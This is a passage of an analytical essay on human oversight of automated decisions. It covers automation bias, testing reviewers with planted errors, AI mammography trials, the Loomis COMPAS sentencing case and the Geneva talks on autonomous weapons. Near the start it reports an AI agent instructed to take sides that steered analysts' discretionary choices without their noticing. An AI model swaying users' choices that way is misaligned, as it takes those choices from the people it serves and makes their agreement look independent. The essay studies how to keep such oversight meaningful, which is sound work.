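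The agent was also instructed to take sides, unlike an ordinary agent. However, an agent without these instructions chose the same five options in 91% of test runs. In one respect, such a shared default is worse than random choice, because it pushes all analysts in the same direction and could make their agreement look like independent confirmation.

The agent does seem to have improved the work in other ways. IT之家 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of the analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it, with median times of 90 and 65 minutes. The researchers did not randomly assign analysts to work with or without AI, so differences between the two groups may explain some of this. But an agent could well reduce mistakes while taking over choices where neither option is a mistake. An office that looked only for mistakes would see that the work had improved without noticing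 that people had lost control of those choices.

### Doctors and a failing machine

The analysts had no wrong recommendations to catch. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether experts notice when a machine starts to fail. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI they had been told was 96% accurate. The AI was correct on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. During the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen came from a different recording, a further clue that something was wrong.

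Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people did unaided. Since there were only two possible answers, anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong in the last block could have scored 100% there by rejecting every recommendation. Afterwards, only six participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. The total rose to 18 when they were asked directly about changes in the system.

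Half of the participants had to record their own judgement before they saw the AI's. Researchers often recommend this to make people think for themselves, but here it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, these participants scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided judgements had not become significantly worse, so they must have been giving up correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgements fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led them to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

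The result is mixed for someone who wants a reviewer as insurance. The participants corrected more than half of the errors in the last block, when the AI alone would have got everything wrong, but they would have done better with no AI at all. Their task was unusually hard because they could not examine a patient or read any notes, which would have given them information independent of the machine. In other ways it was easy, since real malfunctions may be much subtler than a machine that is always wrong, and real doctors are often tired or short of time. The AI also always failed in the same order, so the order itself may have affected the results.

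### Why people stop checking

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. This need not be laziness, since trusting a machine that is right 96% of the time is usually a good way to save effort. But the habit persists when the machine is wrong.

The first answer people see also pulls their own estimates towards it, an effect known as anchoring. The Transmitter recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students false listing prices for a property. The agents' expertise doesn't seem to have made them more independent, since the false prices influenced their valuations as much as the students'. The students admitted this influence, but the agents mostly insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

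Reviewers can also defer too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists had access to an AI that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average they did no better with it, partly because they often overrode it when it was confident. They needed to know when to be sceptical, and telling them to be more sceptical in general would have made the problem worse.

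Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is so hard in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). In the industrial plants she wrote about, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But even highly motivated people cannot watch for rare events for much more than half an hour. Operators also lose skills they do not practise, so they are least prepared when they have to take over, which is usually when something unusual has happened. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which rarely need an operator, may require the most spending on training. She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it manually, which later operators will not have had the chance to learn. The Allegheny call workers may have been such a first generation, since they had made their decisions for years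 without a tool.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi took up loss of skill again in 2026, in connection with AI. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 software developers, in which those who had AI assistance scored lower on comprehension, except when they used it for explanations instead of handing the work over to it. In *Chest auscultation* (2026), Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp similarly suggest that doctors with AI stethoscopes could sharpen their own listening by comparing the machine's output with what they hear. A benefits reviewer could likewise learn from a machine that showed how it had classified each deposit, but would learn very little from one that showed only the word "refuse".

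### Oversight as a justification

If reviewers often fail, a rule that requires them may be worse than no rule. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), after examining 41 such policies. He claims that people mostly cannot do what the policies require, and that the policies make flawed systems look legitimate. An agency can answer every complaint about its algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, and so avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm at all. For example, if someone warns the benefits office that its machine may misread student loans, the office may promise that a reviewer will check every claim, and then feel free to launch the machine without fixing the fault.

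Green proposed that before using an algorithm with human oversight, an agency should have to explain why the algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency intends. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only if it won approval.

His claim about legitimacy is plausible but difficult to test, since we would need to know which systems agencies would have abandoned without the promise of human review. The proposal does not depend on that claim, because it makes sense to test a safeguard before relying on it even if nobody would use it as an excuse. A bigger difficulty is that the proposal places the whole burden of proof on the new system. Suppose the office's clerks get 8% of claims wrong and the machine gets 4% wrong. Nobody has ever asked the clerks to justify their error rate, and claimants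 would go on suffering from their errors while the office gathered evidence about the machine. A short trial with close supervision would reduce the delay, but it would mostly measure reviewers in their first weeks, before the boredom Bainbridge described sets in, so the office would have to test them again later.

### How to test a reviewer

The quickest check is to divide the reviewer's working time by the number of cases. A reviewer who handles 300 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 96 seconds for each, even without breaks. The office should compare this with how long an experienced official takes to read a file and reach a decision without the machine. If that takes ten minutes, one person can properly review only 48 cases a day, so at least some of the 300 approvals must be given without a proper review.

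The office can then add files with recommendations it knows to be wrong, including some that count student loans as income, and see how many the reviewer rejects. Reviewers should know that the office does this but not which files it planted. Before any letters go out, someone has to correct the planted errors that reviewers miss. Airports test screeners in much the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags.

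Suppose the reviewer catches 2 of 20 planted errors. The catch rate is 10%, but with so few cases, luck could have affected it a lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1% to 32%, so true catch rates in that range are reasonably compatible with the result. This is enough to reject a claim that the reviewer catches half of all errors, but not to distinguish a reviewer who catches 5% from one who catches 25%. If the office planted 200 errors and the reviewer caught 20, the interval would narrow to about 6% to 15%.

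The catch rate means little unless the office also knows how often the reviewer rejects correct recommendations. Someone who rejected one recommendation in ten at random, without opening any files, would catch about 10% of the planted errors. The office can do the override calculation once it has both rates and the machine's error rate.

A low override rate proves nothing by itself. Suppose a reviewer changes 100 of 10,000 recommendations, an override rate of 1%. If those were the machine's only errors, the review was perfect. If the machine made 1,000 errors, the reviewer missed at least 900. The reviewer may even have changed 100 correct recommendations and missed every error. A high rate is no better evidence, because it might come from a bad machine or an overconfident reviewer.

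Planted errors have a weakness too, since the measured catch rate may be higher than the rate on an ordinary day. Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. They also make errors more common, which may keep reviewers unusually alert. If 20 of the day's 300 files contain planted errors and the machine gets 4% of the rest wrong, about 10% of the recommendations are wrong that day.

Planted errors also cannot measure influence over claims with no clear right answer. For those, the office could borrow the design of the Anthropic trial. It could take 200 closed files about missed appointments, attach a "pay" or "refuse" recommendation to each at random, and ask officials to decide them again. If they paid 80% of the claims marked "pay" and 30% of those marked "refuse", the recommendation would have shifted their decisions by 50 percentage points. A random recommendation contains no information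 about the claim, so a reviewer who judged independently would show no shift beyond chance. Asking officials how much they rely on the machine would work less well because, as Turner points out, people's own accounts give an incomplete picture of its influence.

### When the machine is better than its reviewer

Bainbridge noticed a deeper problem than boredom. Plant managers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly. This might suggest that no amount of time, training or authority can make the reviewer effective once the machine is clearly better.

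Suppose the machine is right on 95 of 100 claims, a reviewer working alone would be right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. We would expect them to disagree on 23 claims, with the machine right on 19 of these and the reviewer right on 4. A reviewer who overruled the machine at every disagreement would reduce the number of correct decisions from 95 to 80. Even a reviewer who has thought hard about a claim and is sure the machine is wrong should usually defer, unless that confidence is a better guide than it was for the radiologists.

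But reviewers do not have to treat all disagreements alike. Suppose they overrule the machine only when they find a document that contradicts it, such as a letter from the student loan company. If this happens in four of the 23 claims and they are right in three, the number of correct decisions rises from 95 to 97.

Better design can therefore help when it directs reviewers to such evidence. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* recommends predefined plausibility checks against known physiology and the patient's circumstances, with templates and safeguards built into the software so that doctors do not have to improvise. The benefits office's software could show the sender of every large deposit and require the reviewer to confirm that the deposit counts as income. Schlicker and colleagues add that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy doctor to notice a failing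 system, because they can monitor its results across many patients.

These remedies will stop working if the machine also becomes better than the reviewer at finding the contradicting documents. The reviewer can then no longer help correct individual claims, although someone still has to test whether the machine is that good.

Officials are involved in the disputed "good reason" claims so that a person makes the choice, and a recommendation on the screen can defeat that purpose. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could make the best case for every option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. The trial did not test either idea, and the heart-sound study gives some reason to doubt that asking first is enough. Asking first would at least leave a record of how often officials change their minds after seeing the machine's answer. The office could also have the machine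 collect the documents for these claims and make no recommendation.

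## Three decisions worked through: breast screening, sentencing and the use of force

The benefits office is an easy case, because most of its rules are clear and it can correct most of its mistakes with money. Money does much less for a woman whose cancer went unnoticed for two years or a man who served a sentence he did not deserve, and it does nothing for a civilian killed by a missile. People ask for a human in the loop in all three fields, and the four tests help show what each needs one for.

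### Reading a mammogram

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. This finds more cancers than a single reading, but it doubles the work, and experienced readers are scarce. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which AI took over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists.

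*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) describes the procedure, in which the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and all the others went to one. On scans that scored 8 or higher, the AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. The rest were "interval cancers", which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. In each group, about 1.5% of women without cancer had a false alarm.

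The gain in detection may overstate the benefit. The trial's figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a difference of 1.4. Yet interval cancers were only slightly less common with AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), and that difference could easily be due to chance. Without AI, some of the extra cancers might have come to light only after two years, and some might never have caused harm. But the AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89), which is at least a hopeful sign.

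This trial gives screening programmes a good reason to use one radiologist instead of two for most scans. It provides no evidence about using none, because at least one radiologist looked at every scan.

### When no radiologist looks

An earlier Swedish study comes closer to answering that question. Two radiologists and an AI read the scans of the same 55,581 women, so the researchers could work out what different combinations would have found. Sossavi and colleagues give these results:

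| Who reads the scan | Cancers found per 1,000 women | Women recalled per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4.50 | 29.3 |
| AI alone | 4.43 | 15.5 |
| AI and one radiologist | 4.70 | 28.0 |
| AI and two radiologists | 4.84 | 31.0 |

The AI alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists and recalled about half as many women for further tests. For every 1,000 women, adding one radiologist to the AI would find another 0.27 cancers and recall another 12.5 women, which is about 46 extra recalls for each extra cancer. This ratio is uncertain because it is based on a difference of only 15 cancers, but many women would probably accept that many extra recalls to find one more cancer.

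A Spanish trial went further and let AI clear low-risk scans without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists read only about a third of the scans. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer, detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. Recalls rose by 14.8%, and the researchers could not show that this increase was within their preset limit. Since detection rose by nearly the same proportion, a recalled woman was about as likely as before to have cancer. These figures do not include cancers missed in the scans nobody read, which will appear only as interval cancers, diagnosed between screenings.

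AI sometimes recalls more women than human readers do. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a British study of Google's system, the AI found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women and the first human reader found 7.54, but the AI would have recalled 6.5% of women, compared with 5.5% for the reader. Recall rates depend heavily on the threshold at which a system counts a scan as suspicious, and the researchers had to recalibrate that threshold when they moved to live use.

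*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025, concludes that the evidence does not yet support AI as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. It finds that accuracy is high on average but varies so widely that a new programme could not count on getting the average. Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, describes the next large trial, a study of 700,000 women at 30 sites. That trial will not settle the matter either, because AI replaces only the second reader.

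For now, accuracy supports keeping a radiologist for at least the scans that AI does not rate as low risk. Leaving the low-risk scans to AI looks promising but needs studies with longer follow-up. Because accuracy is an instrumental reason for keeping a human involved, the next set of results could change both conclusions.

### Reading, telling and choosing

It is hard to find any other reason for a human to read the scan. Susienka's argument about moral weight does not seem to apply, because whether a scan shows a tumour is a question of fact that does not depend on what the patient deserves or how she wants to live. Under the present system she never meets the radiologists who read her scan, and few patients would feel slighted by that.

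Careful reading is how a radiologist looks after a patient, but it is good care because it finds cancer. If a machine found more cancers with no more false alarms, a clinic that kept the radiologist as the reader out of respect for its patients would misunderstand why they came. Human reading therefore fails the equal-performance test.

A woman whose cancer the AI missed is still owed an explanation, but the person who gives it need not have read her scan. The head of the screening programme chose the system and can answer for it. Appeals are no use here, because a woman who has just been told her scan is clear has no reason to challenge the result. The programme has to check for her by tracing each interval cancer (one diagnosed between screenings) back to the earlier scan and finding out how the AI scored it.

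Somebody also has to set the threshold. With a lower threshold, screening finds more cancers but also frightens more healthy women, and radiological skill cannot determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one more cancer. A radiologist who sees one scan at a time is poorly placed to decide this, but health authorities could consult women about it before screening starts.

A clinician can explain a finding to a patient without having been the one who detected it. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read every scan as usual. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI disagreed, two or three senior readers reviewed the scan. When this led to a recall, a clinician met the woman and explained that the AI had detected something. That clinician needed to know what the finding meant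 and what would happen next, and to have time for the woman's questions.

If she has cancer, she may have to choose between removing the breast and removing only the tumour, followed by radiotherapy. These options can be on a par in Chang's sense, and then the patient should decide, with help from a doctor who can explain what each would be like. Taking radiologists off routine scans might give patients more human attention at this stage. In AJMC's report on the Swedish trial, Gommers hopes that AI will free radiologists for other clinical tasks and so shorten waiting times.

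### Eric Loomis's risk score

In 2013 Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis with five offences related to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant's criminal record and interview answers with data on other offenders. It rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

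Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The company kept its method secret, so he could not check how it had arrived at the scores, and he thought the court had sentenced him on data about other people. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It reasoned that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers about his record, and that judges could still reach an individual sentence because they were free to disagree with the score. Wisconsin's corrections department expected its own staff to disagree with such scores in about 10% of cases.

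The court did limit how judges may use a score. They may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. They may consider it when deciding whether he can live safely under supervision in the community, but it may not be the decisive factor. They must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Each report must also include warnings for judges, including that the method is secret and that some studies question whether the tool rates too many minority offenders as high risk.

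### Whether the safeguard was real

A judge may use the score to help decide whether an offender can live safely in the community, but not to determine whether he goes to prison. For someone in Loomis's position, these are nearly the same question, because ruling out probation meant sending him to prison.

The demand for independent reasons is also easier to meet than it sounds. Loomis faced up to 17 and a half years, and the seriousness of a crime can support many sentences within such a range. Suppose a judge would have given four years without the score and gives six after seeing it. She can truthfully cite the crime and the defendant's record as grounds for six years, which satisfies the rule even though the score added two.

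Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it. This distinction makes sense for a single case but cannot hold across all of them, because a score with any weight will change the outcome for some defendants whose cases were close. There would be no point in giving judges a score that never changed an outcome.

The trial judge later said that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without the score, and the Supreme Court accepted this. He may well be right, but his sincere report is weak evidence of whether the score influenced him. The analysts who followed an AI agent's randomly chosen preferences also mostly regarded the resulting recommendation as their own.

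A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argues that the written warnings are unlikely to help. The warnings mention criticisms of the tool without indicating how strong they are, so a judge cannot tell how much to discount the score. The judge also cannot examine the tool's secret method, and a high score may anchor the judge's decision unnoticed. Justice Shirley Abrahamson admitted that the court itself had struggled to understand COMPAS and "needed all the help it could get".

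The Dane County bail trial, also in Wisconsin, provides some evidence on the other side. Seeing a different tool's recommendation changed the judge's decisions only slightly, and the judge did better than the tool. The safeguard in Loomis still looks weak as written, but some judges may be independent enough not to need it. Courts could test this by withholding scores from a random selection of reports, as the Dane County researchers did, and comparing the sentences.

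### If the score were perfect

Suppose a new version of COMPAS predicted without error who would commit another crime. It would make no errors that could be racially biased, and nobody could complain that it described groups instead of individuals. It still could not determine a sentence, because, as the Wisconsin court observed, sentences also serve to punish people for what they have done and to deter others. A judge could not use a forecast of someone's behaviour to decide how much punishment they deserve.

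The court's treatment of gender shows how the two can conflict. It let COMPAS take gender into account because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored this would misjudge both. That is a good reason if the aim is to forecast. But suppose a brother and sister with identical records rob a shop together, and he gets a longer sentence because he is a man. He could fairly object that the court had punished him for a statistic about men, even an accurate one. He would still have a complaint if a perfect forecast added time beyond what he deserved for the robbery.

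A more sophisticated machine might take account of desert and mercy as well as risk. If it did this better than judges, Huq's argument would favour it, though people who disagree about the purposes of punishment would also disagree about what "better" meant. The arguments from respect and legitimacy are strongest here, because the decision is grave and the defendant cannot choose another court. On Susienka's view, somebody must still be prepared to impose the sentence on the individual defendant, however accurate the machine is.

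To serve these purposes, a human would have to hear the defendant before the sentence took effect, understand what the score measured, be free to reject it, and answer for the result in open court. A legislature can set the range of sentences beforehand, but it cannot consider Eric Loomis's particular case, and an appeal might come only after he had served part of his sentence.

Courts could make the limit on risk scores firmer by having the judge record the longest sentence the crime deserves before seeing the score. The score could then shorten the sentence or shape the conditions of supervision, but it could not raise the sentence above that maximum. This fits one use the Wisconsin court approved, keeping low-risk offenders out of prison. It is not a complete solution, since a man denied a shorter sentence because of a high score may reasonably feel that he is being punished for the score.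 But the score could not add years that no judge thought he deserved. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests going further and excluding tools whose makers keep their methods secret.

### Force and the Geneva talks

On 21 November 2026, after thirteen years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

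Agreement on general principles had come more easily. In March, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the draft text's statement that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. Almost everyone can accept this, because it doesn't specify which human is responsible or what that person must have known. A state could comply by holding responsible either the general who approved a weapon or an operator who had three seconds to object.

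The American standard is similarly open. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It does not require a person to approve each target. What counts as appropriate can vary with the weapon and the situation, which is sensible, since shooting down a missile and attacking a village call for different precautions. But this flexibility gives outsiders little basis for saying that anyone has breached the standard.

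Judgement also differs from control. A commander may judge an area carefully before launching a weapon that searches it for hours, yet have no control over what happens to refugees who arrive later. An army that asks only for good judgement could be satisfied with her conduct, while one that asks for control would want her to be able to see the refugees and stop the weapon.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants firmer limits. Its statement of 18 November, *Autonomous weapons* (2026), warned states to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. Three days after the Geneva agreement, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric gave the same message in a speech to the UN Security Council (ICRC, 2026). The ICRC worries most that users of these weapons probably will not know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and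 where (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, ICRC, 2026).

### Limits beforehand or a decision for each attack

Wood relies on limits set beforehand, while Amoroso and Tamburrini usually want a person to choose the target. The ICRC's proposals suggest a way to decide which approach fits which cases. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and to restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military "by nature".

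A tank is a military objective by nature, so it will still be one an hour later. A farmhouse becomes a military objective only through its use, for instance while a sniper fires from it, and may stop being one when he leaves. People change status even faster. A soldier is a lawful target until he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and this can happen after a commander sets a weapon's limits but before the weapon detects him. Limits set beforehand work best for facts that will still be true when the weapon strikes, so they suit objects much better than people.

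They also work only if the weapon does what its user expects. The ICRC's paper treats adequate predictability and reliability as essential to meaningful control. According to Reaching Critical Will, some participants in the talks complained early in 2026 that the draft no longer included such language.

This argument is about mistakes, so it would weaken if machines learned to recognise surrender as well as soldiers do. The arguments from respect would remain, but they support a slightly different line. Most tanks have people inside, and a crew killed because a machine recognised the shape of its vehicle deserves as much consideration as an infantryman. One could reply that a weapon that targets people uses a person's own body as the pattern to match, while the crew dies because of the machine it is operating. This reply has some force, though the difference would probably matter little to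 the crew.

Missile defence is the clearest case for acting without a human decision at the time. The interceptor has to act within seconds, and the incoming missile has nobody aboard whom an automated decision could disrespect. The commander still has to make sure that the system can tell a missile from an airliner, and someone should watch it if there is time to intervene. A weapon that searches a town for individuals who fit a description is at the other extreme. It relies on the facts most likely to change, and it makes the gravest possible decision about a person. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) urges states to revisit a specific ban on such weapons.

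"A human decision for each attack" need not mean separate approval for every shot. An officer who has seen a column of ten tanks can decide to attack all ten. She needs recent information about the targets and their surroundings from a source other than the machine's own label, enough time to question that information, and the authority to refuse, none of which she gets from approving a name on a screen.

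Armies will object that an enemy who accepts no such limits will be faster. This objection is serious where speed protects people, as in missile defence, but much less persuasive for attacks on individuals, which an army can often postpone. If no one has time to consider whether a person should die, that is at least as good a reason not to send the weapon as to remove the human. On present evidence, limits set beforehand seem to be enough for some attacks on objects but not for attacks aimed at people.

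### Three humans in the loop

| | Breast screening | Sentencing | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal performance: does the reason for a human survive? | Not for reading scans | Yes, on grounds of respect and legitimacy | Yes, on grounds of responsibility and respect |
| Unknown presence: does it survive secrecy? | Yes, since fewer errors help anyway | Only partly, since a hidden judge cannot answer to the defendant | Mostly, though someone must be able to answer for the deaths |
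| Inactive human: is a bare signature enough? | No | No, but a judge who considers the case may agree with the score | No, but an officer who considers the target may agree with the machine |
| Other place: could the human act earlier or later? | Yes, if AI alone proves as accurate | No, someone must judge before the sentence begins | Sometimes for objects, not for people |
| Person needed | A radiologist for now, and a clinician to tell the patient | A judge who hears the defendant | A commander who knows the weapon and the target |
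| What that person must be able to do | Find cancers the AI misses without too many false alarms | Reject the score and justify the sentence | Refuse or call off the attack on current information |

A law that required "a human in the loop" in all three fields would treat the radiologist, the judge and the commander as interchangeable, although their roles differ. A radiologist who never changes a result is wasting time that patients could use, but a judge who agrees with every recommendation may still be giving each defendant what the court owes him. The radiologist can do the job without meeting the patient, whereas it would be strange for a judge to sentence a defendant he had never met. The commander may have to make the decisive choice before the machine has found anything.
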